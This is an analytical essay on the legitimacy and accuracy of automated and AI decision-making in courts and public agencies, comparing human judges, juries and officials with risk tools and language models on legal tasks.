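*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach is consistent, but the choice is arbitrary. If shoe colour happened to predict speed very well, the coach would pick a fast team, but a rejected runner would learn nothing about their own running that they could dispute or improve.

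The law professor Eric Posner defended the third premise in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that language models write plausible legal arguments, but that it is not clear that these arguments are "the motivations for their actual decisions".

Judges' stated reasons can also differ from their real ones. Posner describes this gap and counts it as an obstacle for AI, because language models learn from published opinions, which give the public justification and leave out much of what moved the judge. But if a decision must rest on its stated reasons, many human judgments fail as well, and American juries usually give no reasons at all. A simple program that follows a published flowchart, by contrast, can output the exact grounds for its decision.

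*When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias. A written reason need not describe the official's thinking accurately to be useful, because other people can test it against the evidence and the law.

Strandburg's account explains why human judges should write reasons even if they don't fully know why they decided as they did. It also makes the second premise hard to defend, because if a reason only has to survive testing, a machine's reasons might too. A language model could still write a sound opinion in one case and decide the next on an unrelated feature of the file, but a court could check for that by altering the facts the opinion relies on and seeing whether the decision changes. The argument is therefore stronger against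 opaque systems that nobody has tested in this way than against machines in general.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own defence on equality between citizens. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. They call this *role-reversibility*. Human judges and jurors know they could one day be the defendant, which gives them a sense of "there but for the grace of God go I". A machine cannot go to prison or lose its children. If equality requires role-reversibility, a machine cannot be a legitimate judge, however accurate.

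Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members come from the public and return to it. They think this is among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason. They would accept robot jurors only once there are robot defendants. American law may already contain a version of this rule. Huq notes that defendants have mostly used the constitutional right to a jury to stop judges from taking over the jury's role, and that a right strong enough to exclude a judge should also exclude a machine.

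Juries also show that the arguments for human judgement don't all support the same institutions. The argument from role-reversibility strongly supports a jury that returns a verdict without explanation, but the argument that decisions should come with reasons counts against it.

Human judges often fall short of the ideal too. A well-paid judge will probably never depend on the benefit they are cutting off, and a judge deciding an asylum claim does not normally face deportation from the same country. The argument is strongest for criminal law, which applies to everyone.

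Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that a society with AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. Role-reversibility guards, for example, against the danger that judges who never had to live under their own rulings might favour their own class. An AI judge has no salary or social position to protect, so that danger is smaller, although its owners may have interests of their own.

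The disagreement is over whether role-reversibility, the condition that those who judge could also be judged, is a safeguard or part of equality itself. A safeguard could be replaced by a better one, but if being governed by one's equals is valuable in its own right, no improvement in the machine can make up for losing that. Many people find the second view appealing, but it is difficult to prove to someone who doesn't.

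### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add an argument from mercy, drawing on ancient writers such as Aristotle and Seneca. They argue that a humane legal system must sometimes be merciful, and that judges find it easier to be merciful when they can imagine themselves in the defendant's place. Because they also hold that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle, they conclude that a humane system would need human judges even if machines produced better results by every other measure.

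Mercy, as people usually understand it, goes to someone who has no right to it, which supports the claim that mercy cannot be automated. Anyone could program a machine to be lenient, for example by taking a year off the sentence of every defendant who was caring for a sick parent. But all such defendants could then demand the reduction, so it would be an ordinary rule rather than mercy.

Solove and Matsumi think that good decisions about people often combine consistency with "some swerves for special cases", and that machines are good only at the consistency. They also think emotion can help a judge's thinking, not merely cloud it, and cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that emotions help people recognise what is valuable. In experiments that Posner described in his lecture, how sympathetic a defendant was made no difference to AI models' decisions but slightly swayed human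 judges. He compared the models to law students, who also tend to apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

Sympathy can also lead judges to treat people unequally. A judge may feel more sympathy for a defendant who reminds them of their own children, and Coglianese and Lai cite research that found sentences vary with race. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and the judge spares only one, the other has a fair complaint. Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency can limit the damage, because a biased judge harms only the people who come before that judge. That is a good reason to have many decision-makers, but it doesn't show that any of them uses mercy well.

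Courts could also keep mercy without keeping the rest of the process human. A program could calculate the ordinary sentence, and a judge could then reduce it but not increase it. The argument from mercy supports giving a person the power to show mercy much more strongly than it supports requiring a person to do all the judging.

### Someone to answer for the use of force

Supporters of mandatory review want an official who can answer for each decision, especially when the state uses force. A government that locks someone up should be able to name the person who made that decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that software spreads responsibility so widely that nobody seems to have made the decision. If so, imprisonment by machine is illegitimate even when the prisoner is guilty and the sentence is reasonable.

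Posner seems to share this view, at least for evenly balanced cases, where he wants a person rather than a language model to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". A person is no more accurate than a machine at flipping a coin, so his preference must depend on something other than accuracy.

Posner also described a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this in writing, so other lawyers could criticise the method as well as the answer. Posner expects judges to rely more on AI behind the scenes without always admitting it. A litigant would then still have a named human judge, but might be contesting reasoning that the judge did not do.

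Defenders of automation can answer that people are responsible for automated systems too. A minister who orders a program to stop payments after three missed appointments has made a decision that voters and courts can challenge. Huq thinks this blurs the line between human and machine decisions, and that the dispute is really about when people take part. Human judges don't always prevent injustice either. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because of faulty accounting software, even though people decided every case.

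Still, the minister has never thought about the particular person whose payments stop. That seems acceptable for a small fixed penalty, but it is harder to accept for a prison sentence, where the person can reasonably expect somebody to have considered their case before using force against them.

### Judging people by other people's records

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected to the trial court's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, partly because it relied on statistics about other people. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge and said the score gave the judge "more complete information". It also ruled, as Huq reports, that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

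The defendant's complaint suggests a general argument. Justice requires a court to judge people on their own conduct and circumstances. A court that punishes someone because of a statistical forecast judges them as a member of a group, which is unjust even if the forecast is accurate.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants are identical in all the data a program records, and that 700 of them would reoffend if released. A perfectly calibrated program gives each of them a 70 percent risk of reoffending. A judge who jails all 1,000 on that score jails 300 people who would have committed no further crime, and the program's data could not have distinguished them from the rest. If 990 would reoffend instead of 700, the judge still jails ten people who would not, and those ten have the same complaint as the 300. The other 990 can object too, because the court is punishing them for something they have not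 done yet. Solove and Matsumi add that whether someone reoffends depends partly on the sentence, including the training they receive and the people they meet in prison.

Human judges also generalise, however. A judge who believes that young first offenders with jobs seldom reoffend is using statistics that were collected less carefully. Huq considers whether the right to an individual decision could support a general right to a human decision, and concludes that it does not.

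A hearing gives people a chance to say what sets them apart from the group. Solove and Matsumi worry that machines discard whatever they cannot turn into numbers. That concern applies well to risk scores like COMPAS, but less well to language models, which can read a defendant's letter or a transcript of the hearing. The remaining objection is to punishing people for what they might do, and it applies equally to a human judge who does so without a computer.

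### People who get no hearing at all

All these arguments compare the machine with a human judge who has time to listen, and many people never get such a judge. The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges compute rather than deliberate and cannot make people feel heard, but somebody whose case has been pending in an Indian court for 30 years does not feel heard either.

Suppose a court receives 5,000 small claims a year and its judges can hear 1,000. If the court insists on human judges, 1,000 people get a person who listens and answers for the result, and the other 4,000 get no decision. Respect for those 4,000 seems a reason to offer them a machine's decision, particularly if they can refuse it and keep their place in the queue. Strict rules for public courts may also push disputes into private arbitration, where Posner thinks AI could be adopted first. The American Arbitration Association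 has already developed an AI-driven platform.

This reply is much weaker for sentencing. Someone with a small claim wants a decision and loses money without one, while few defendants want to be sentenced. Victims and people jailed before trial do suffer from delay, but a court could shorten their wait by automating its paperwork and leaving the judgement to a person.

### How fair people think robot judges are

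If human judges offer something that machines cannot, we might expect ordinary people to notice. Their opinions also matter because people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with American adults. Participants read about John Smith, who lost his case. In the first experiment, he sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail story. The researchers randomly varied whether the decision-maker was a person or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and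 emotions.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

| | First experiment (2020) | Second experiment (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

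In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But the same improvements raised human judges' ratings by about as much, so a human judge who offered both was still rated fairer than the algorithm.

The gap was not clearly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera. This is some evidence against the view that the public sees sentencing as a specially human task, although the first experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

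Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap in the bail story. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for about 29 percent, and the belief that it was less thorough for 27 percent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and doubts about whether he felt he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2 percent. These estimates require strong assumptions that nobody can verify. If they are roughly right, more than half of the gap comes from beliefs about how well the algorithm does the job, and better algorithms might close that part. About 30 percent remains unexplained, and some of it could be a simple preference for a human judge.

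More recent experiments have also tested a mixed procedure, in which a person makes the final decision after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 7,651 participants in total. The mixed procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human judge barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones but saw mixed decisions as about as fair as human decisions.

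Surveys seem to conflict on how much people mind AI making legal decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on parole without human supervision and 26 percent would let it assist. Yet The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* reports that nearly half of Americans would prefer an AI judge to a human one if they were in court. The wording may explain much of the difference. Rutgers asked what people would allow AI to do, while Harris asked which judge they would want for themselves. Eight in ten people in the Harris poll also thought the courts were biased.

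Distrust of human courts may also explain some differences between groups, since people who expect unfair treatment from a human judge may feel they have less to lose with an AI judge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes an American study in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) summarises an early version of the 2026 experiments, in which Black participants saw a smaller fairness gap between robot and human courts than White participants did.

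None of this can settle whether machine judgement is wrong. The clearest reason is that a glance from a human was enough to close the gap in the 2026 experiments. Someone who believes a defendant is owed real consideration cannot accept a glance as a substitute, however satisfied observers are. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad automated process look legitimate. The earlier robot court article raises a similar worry about hearings that never affect the outcome and explanations that are soothing but false.

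Public feeling can also wrongly favour human decisions. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a very effective computer program for finding dangerous water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer of them. Opinions will probably change as people get used to AI, but if being judged by a machine wrongs defendants today, it will still wrong them when everyone is comfortable with it.

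### Which decisions the argument covers

The argument is strongest for sentencing. There is often no single correct sentence, mercy has an obvious role, the state is using force, and the judge could in principle be in the defendant's place. Child custody disputes are similar, because a judge has to weigh the child's safety, stability and ties to each parent, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about the result.

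A criminal verdict is different because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. A more accurate machine therefore has an advantage here, and the case for a human jury has to rely on role-reversibility and on having someone answer for the punishment.

Asylum claims that depend on whether an official believes the applicant are harder still. The case for a human decision is good, but it depends more on individual attention and the giving of reasons than on mercy or equality, since the account is either true or false and the judge is unlikely ever to be in the applicant's position. A frightened person may tell a true story badly, and an applicant needs to know exactly what the official doubted in order to answer it. It would also be very difficult to show that a machine was right 99 percent of the time, because officials can seldom find out afterwards who was telling the truth.

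The argument plausibly does not cover entitlement rules that only require arithmetic. If a pension depends only on someone's age and years of contributions, the rule and the figures are the real reasons for the result. The legislature wrote the rule, and the calculation uses the person's own record. An official who paid one pensioner extra out of sympathy would be breaking the law.

Many benefit decisions combine arithmetic with judgement. A computer can count how many appointments a job seeker has missed and work out the penalty. But a person should decide whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, even if the decision affects only a fortnight's payment.

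## How accurate people and machines are at legal decisions

Defenders of automation argue that a public body may use a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace. Applying that test requires knowing how many mistakes the staff make, which legal institutions seldom measure. Researchers and auditors have produced estimates for American juries, food stamp offices and the British asylum system, but they define mistakes differently in each case.

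### Juries and judges

Judge and jury agreed in 77 percent of 290 trials, and from this Spencer estimated that juries are right about 87 percent of the time. The same rate of agreement also fits an accuracy of 13 percent, because a judge and jury who were each wrong 87 percent of the time would agree just as often, but Spencer took the higher figure. The calculation assumes that judges and juries err independently and that judges are no more accurate than juries. Both assumptions probably make the estimate for juries too high. If judges were ten percentage points more accurate, it would fall to 82 percent. Spencer therefore treats 87 percent as a ceiling.

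The same method gives 89 percent for a study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s, in which judge and jury agreed 80 percent of the time. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues compared the two sets of trials, held almost 50 years apart, and found essentially the same rate of agreement.

An agreement rate can't separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. To do that, Spencer also used the judge's and jurors' ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how strongly the evidence favoured one side in each of the 290 trials. Spencer fitted a statistical model in which every defendant is truly guilty or innocent, and this hidden fact influences both the verdicts and the ratings. The table gives the results of Spencer's preferred version, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error shows how far chance might move an estimate, and the true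 value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25 percent (7) | 37 percent (9) |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14 percent (3) | 2 percent (2) |
| Convictions that are wrong | 10 percent (3) | 13 percent (5) |
| Verdicts that are correct | 83 percent (3) | 88 percent (4) |

The model estimates that about 81 of the 290 defendants were innocent. Juries convicted roughly 20 of them and acquitted 29 of the 209 guilty defendants. Innocent defendants therefore faced a higher risk of a wrong verdict than guilty ones, even though there were fewer wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. About 10 percent of convictions were wrong, so the juries' precision was about 90 percent.

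The judges would have made fewer mistakes overall but convicted more innocent people. A government that replaced juries with judges to raise accuracy could therefore imprison more innocent defendants. The gap between 37 and 25 percent has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance. But Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that judges convict more often than juries when the evidence is neither strong nor weak, which suggests that judges require less certainty to convict.

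These estimates are uncertain. A lying witness may convince both judge and jury, and the model may then classify an innocent defendant as guilty. The 290 trials also came from only four places. Researchers chose two of these because their juries often failed to reach a verdict, but the analysis leaves out the trials in which that happened. Spencer does not generalize the results beyond the sample.

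Other researchers count exonerations. Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Lawyers and courts re-examine death sentences far more thoroughly than other convictions, so more of the mistakes come to light. The figure is consistent with Spencer's 10 percent because it is a minimum and covers a different type of case. Spencer's trials exclude guilty pleas, which produce most American convictions, so the overall rate of wrongful conviction remains unknown.

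### Food stamp and asylum offices

Ho and colleagues report that nearly half of US food stamp denials in 2023 were still improper or lacked adequate notice. When the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme, reviews a decision to deny, end or suspend benefits, it checks whether the decision was accurate, staff followed the procedure, the household got a clear and accurate notice, and everything happened on time. Denying benefits to a family that earned too much to qualify therefore counts as an error if the letter informing them was confusing.

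The national case and procedural error rate rose from 23 percent in 2016 to 43.81 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to the federal table in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, published by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). Pennsylvania's rate was 29 percent and Georgia's was 82 percent. The states apply largely the same federal rules, so much of that difference probably comes from how they run their offices. A later NCDHHS table, *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025), gives a provisional national rate of 38.52 percent.

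By another official measure, the same offices are close to 90 percent accurate. The Department of Agriculture reported a payment error rate of 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments (USDA, 2026). This rate is a share of benefit dollars and covers only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families that an office wrongly turned away.

Neither figure gives the share of refused households that were eligible. To compare a machine with its staff, an agency would need that share, so it would have to report the accuracy of the decision separately from the other three checks. If it compared the machine's wrong decisions with the 44 percent total, even a poor machine would look good.

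In 2024, the British Home Office's own checks found that only 52 percent of its asylum decisions met its standards, according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems. The National Audit Office reported "significant or fail errors" in 42 percent of decisions sampled over the year to May 2025. These checks assess how well officials handled a case, not whether the result was right.

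Appeals provide more evidence about results. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* records that judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5 percent of them, or about 5,600. Of the 26,067 appeals that ended that year, another 31 percent, about 8,100, ended because one side withdrew. In the vast majority of these, the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal, either to grant asylum or to decide again. If that were true of all the withdrawals, the original refusal would have failed to stand in just over half of the appeals that ended. The true share is lower, since some applicants gave up and the Home Office may refuse others a second time. Still, counting only the judges' decisions misses many refusals that the Home Office was unwilling to defend.

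Comparing those appeals with the 80,264 refusals the Home Office issued in the same year would be misleading, because the two groups mostly concern different people, as AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice* warns. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* instead follows the same claims over time. For claims made between 2007 and 2020, the share granted was on average 21 percentage points higher at the latest decision than at the first.

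Some of those changes did not correct a mistake. War may have broken out in the applicant's country after the first decision, or new documents may have arrived. But even if only half of the changes corrected a mistake, about one first decision in ten was wrong, not counting wrongful grants and the wrongful refusals that nobody challenged. It is therefore doubtful that British asylum officials were right 90 percent of the time.

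That inference depends on the quality of the later decisions. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, by Britain's borders inspector (ICIBI), makes this point about a separate review process inside the Home Office. It says that the rate at which reviewers overturn decisions indicates the quality of those decisions only if the reviews are sound and dissatisfied people think them worth requesting.

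Human accuracy also changes with workload. *An inspection of asylum casework* covers the second half of 2025, when officials were clearing a backlog. A summary by EIN, an immigration law service, reports that chief inspector John Tuckett said the quality of decisions had fallen to an "unacceptable level", and that inspectors thought pressure for productivity had contributed. A machine that was more accurate than these officials might not be if they had more time for each case.

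Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme variation between asylum judges too, even though courts assigned the cases at random. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases, so the variation can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose one judge grants 80 percent of claims and another grants 20 percent. If both heard the same cases, they would disagree on at least 60 percent of them. If each case has one right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 30 percent, though the calculation doesn't show which judge is wrong.

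### Language models on legal problems

Language models have improved so quickly that a test result means little without the model's release date. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Posner and Saran gave it an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent.

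As Posner said in his lecture, sympathy swayed the judges but not the model. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked. Their experiment compares styles of judging rather than scoring accuracy, because someone who thinks judges should bend a precedent to avoid an unjust result would prefer the judges' answers.

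Their follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, used legal questions that did have correct answers. It repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to work out which state's law applied after a road accident. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each decision-maker gave the legally correct answer.

| | Released | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100 percent |
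| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 | 92 percent |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75 percent |
| 61 federal judges | | 52 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50 percent |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50 percent |

This is good evidence that the best models can apply a known rule to agreed facts more reliably than judges in the same exercise. It is much weaker evidence about how models would compare with judges in a trial. The researchers had already settled what happened in the accident, so nobody had to decide which driver was lying or notice that a document was missing. They had also fixed the correct answer in advance, which is easy with a precise rule but harder with a legal standard that leaves the judge some discretion, such as a duty to act reasonably. A judge who gave a different answer under a standard may have used that discretion properly.

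Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. That seems an incomplete explanation of the judges' low score. They did not favour the more sympathetic party in the road accident experiment, so compassion for that party can't explain it. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said in his lecture that the judges answered inconsistently and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Some may also have taken less care over an exercise than they would over a real case.

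Newer models do less well on a broader test. *JusticeAxis* (2026), published in October, scores several parts of each judgment, including the sentence, against reference answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 84 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 79 percent. Both commercial models did worst on the sentence, at 74 and 68 percent. Three models that anyone can download and run averaged between 32 and 58 percent. Public bodies may prefer such models for security reasons. The developers of the commercial models have since released stronger ones, but results on comparable legal tests are not yet available for them.

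*JusticeAxis* also sorts judgments by whether they come closest to the reference answer, to rigid rule-following, or to discretion with no basis in law. Claude Sonnet 5 was too rigid in 12 percent of cases and ungrounded in 4 percent. Gemma 4 31B, one of the downloadable models, was too rigid in 20 percent and ungrounded in 45 percent. Adding a legal search tool to another downloadable model, Qwen3.8-27B, cut its ungrounded judgments from 30 percent to under 2 percent, while rigid ones rose from 15 to 18 percent. Access to the law can apparently prevent many ungrounded judgments without making a model any better at identifying cases that call for an exception to a rule.

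Writing a judgment is harder still, at least for the models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025). Researchers gave them the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but less than 40 percent for legal reasoning. Experts on the marking committee thought one answer would have been "disqualified outright" in a real exam, and warned that fluent writing could fool inexperienced lawyers. Another language model marked the same answers and gave substantially different grades. An agency that used a second model to grade its system could therefore badly misjudge the system's accuracy.

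### Whether the answers stay the same

A decision-maker who answers the same question differently depending on its wording must be wrong some of the time. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a policy that covers car "accessories" covers a satellite navigation system. The researchers worded each question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered.

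In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model answered that the customer was covered for some wordings of the question and not covered for others. GPT-4, from 2023, was among the most consistent models, but it gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in only 68 of the 138 disputes. Six models gave almost the same answer to every dispute when asked in the simplest way.

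The models were old even when the study appeared. They ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to versions of Llama 3 from 2024, and none of them could reason at length before answering. The researchers also took each model's first word as its answer, and some of the wordings contained a double negative that might confuse a person too. The study gives strong reason not to use a cheap model in this way, but it is weak evidence about the models that scored 100 percent on the road accident problems.

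*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It compares people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts use constantly. The models' typical answers were fairly close to people's, but the models' answers varied far less. Less variation is good for a claimant who fears being assigned a harsh official. But twelve runs of the same model would mostly repeat one view, so they would not replace the discussion among twelve jurors who may see a dispute differently and have to persuade each other.

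The answer can also depend on who argues the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), some models argued as advocates and 20 model set-ups acted as judges, all reading identical material. Better arguments could persuade every major model tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. Good advocates can sway human judges too. But most people appealing against an asylum refusal cannot find a legal aid lawyer, as ECRE notes, so a model that responds strongly to skilful argument would favour the government's side. In the tests, a model judge also occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that favoured the other.

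Different models can disagree even when each is consistent. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 answers from five models about whether to break a contract. In each case the promisor had a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in the same month as GPT-5, 3.9 percent of the time. All five models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract became profitable.

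This study has no accuracy score either, because lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether a contract is a moral promise or a choice between performing and paying damages. It also asked the models to advise one party, which is not a judge's task. Even so, its results weaken the argument that software treats like cases alike, which is true only while everyone uses the same model with the same instructions. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's lawyer raised its rate of recommending a breach by 24.4 percentage points, while the same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21 points. Two benefit offices with different suppliers could therefore judge identical claimants by different values that nobody chose.

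In *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in January 2026, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue that consistency alone would not be enough for models interpreting legal texts. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is consistent, whatever the temperature. They argue that a court that asks a model what a word means needs evidence that the answer reflects how people use the word. The results on reasonableness later that year supply some of the evidence they wanted, at least for the 25 questions tested.

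### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts were using machines to predict behaviour long before they used language models. Most of these tools are more like a points system than modern AI. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult before deciding on bail, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of advanced machine learning to predict behaviour, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

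Researchers usually measure these tools by their *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the decision threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of six tools used before trial found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The larger studies of sentencing tools found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75.

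An AUC of 0.70 does not mean 70 percent accuracy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and the scores of reoffenders and others each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the court sets a threshold that catches half of the reoffenders, the tool flags those 150 people and about 160 who would not have reoffended. Its precision is 48 percent, and its accuracy is 69 percent, slightly lower than the 70 percent achieved by predicting that nobody would reoffend.

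The scores may also hide differences between groups. In 11 studies, the tools generally predicted about equally well for defendants of different races, but three of the studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Most of this research tests whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. A tool can pass that test and still wrongly flag more people in one group than in another. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can satisfy both tests.

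A weak tool may still be better than a judge, but the two are hard to compare. In one well-known experiment, members of the public who predicted reoffending from short descriptions did about as well as COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. However, they learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do, and people in later experiments did considerably worse without this feedback. All of them worked from tidy summaries, whereas a judge also sees a defendant's manner and clothes and hears from victims and police. Some of that extra information is useful and some is distracting.

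In studies of real judges, researchers can see whether a defendant reoffended only if the judge released them, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, and a judge jails 200 of them because of something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court. Of the 800 whom the judge releases, 160 reoffend, or 20 percent. A researcher who assumes that the jailed defendants are equally risky will conclude that only 40 of them would have reoffended if released. If the true number is 100, or half, the judge was right to treat them differently, and the researcher has mistaken the judge's extra knowledge for an error.

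Judges may also jail a low-risk offender as punishment, so a decision to jail doesn't always reveal a bad prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with both problems better than most studies. They examined bail decisions in a place where judges were legally required to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. This let the researchers observe what happened when lenient judges released the kind of defendants strict judges jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what would have happened if they had been released.

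"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that following a program's forecasts in bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Supporters usually quote the alternative, a 42 percent cut in jailing with no increase in crime. "Crime" in this study mostly meant failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their general approach without the distractions of particular days and cases.

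Other results are less favourable to machines. Rambachan (2024) used the same data and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in prediction. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether replacing all of them would help depended on how one weighs jailing against crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment tool made more mistakes than judges and recommended harsh bail conditions too often. The performance of Kleinberg and colleagues' program is therefore a poor guide to that of the simpler tools courts use.

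### Which tasks favour the machine

Checking documents is probably the task where machines can most easily make fewer mistakes than people. Many of the failures behind the food stamp figures are clerical, such as an office missing a deadline, skipping a required step or sending an unclear letter. A program can look for these in every file, and a person can then confirm its findings in a few minutes. Most of the evidence concerns the mistakes people make, because agencies publish few tests of the programs.

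The best models also have an advantage in applying a clear rule to agreed facts. But the road accident experiment is only one exercise, and a real agency's system may first have to find the right rule. Ho and colleagues describe how New York City's official chatbot failed at this in 2024. It told landlords that they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and that they could not evict tenants who refused to pay rent. Both statements were wrong, and the first harmed tenants while the second harmed landlords. An agency would have to test a model on the agency's own rules and its claimants' questions before relying on a score from a different set of problems.

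Nobody has shown that machines are better than people at *finding facts* from conflicting testimony. People's record is poor enough to make the question worth asking, but none of these experiments gave a model a disputed set of events and checked its answer against the truth. Researchers could learn more by having a model read trial transcripts and record its own verdict. Some statistical methods can allow for mistakes that judge and jury share, but they need a third opinion on each case, as Spencer points out, and a model could provide it.

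Predicting behaviour is the task with the most evidence, and the one a 90 percent standard suits least. A well-built program can probably rank defendants by risk more consistently than many judges. But a tool with an AUC of about 0.7 can reach 90 percent accuracy only when the event is so rare or so common that making the same prediction for everyone would be about as accurate.

*Open-ended judgement*, such as choosing a sentence, is the hardest to score. Models score lower on sentencing than on other parts of a case, but the score only measures how closely they match a reference answer, and experienced judges would not all match it either. An agency or court that automated such decisions would have to choose between models that give different answers, and no accuracy test could rank the reasons behind them. It might have to choose again each time the supplier released a new version.

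## Whether human review catches the machine's mistakes

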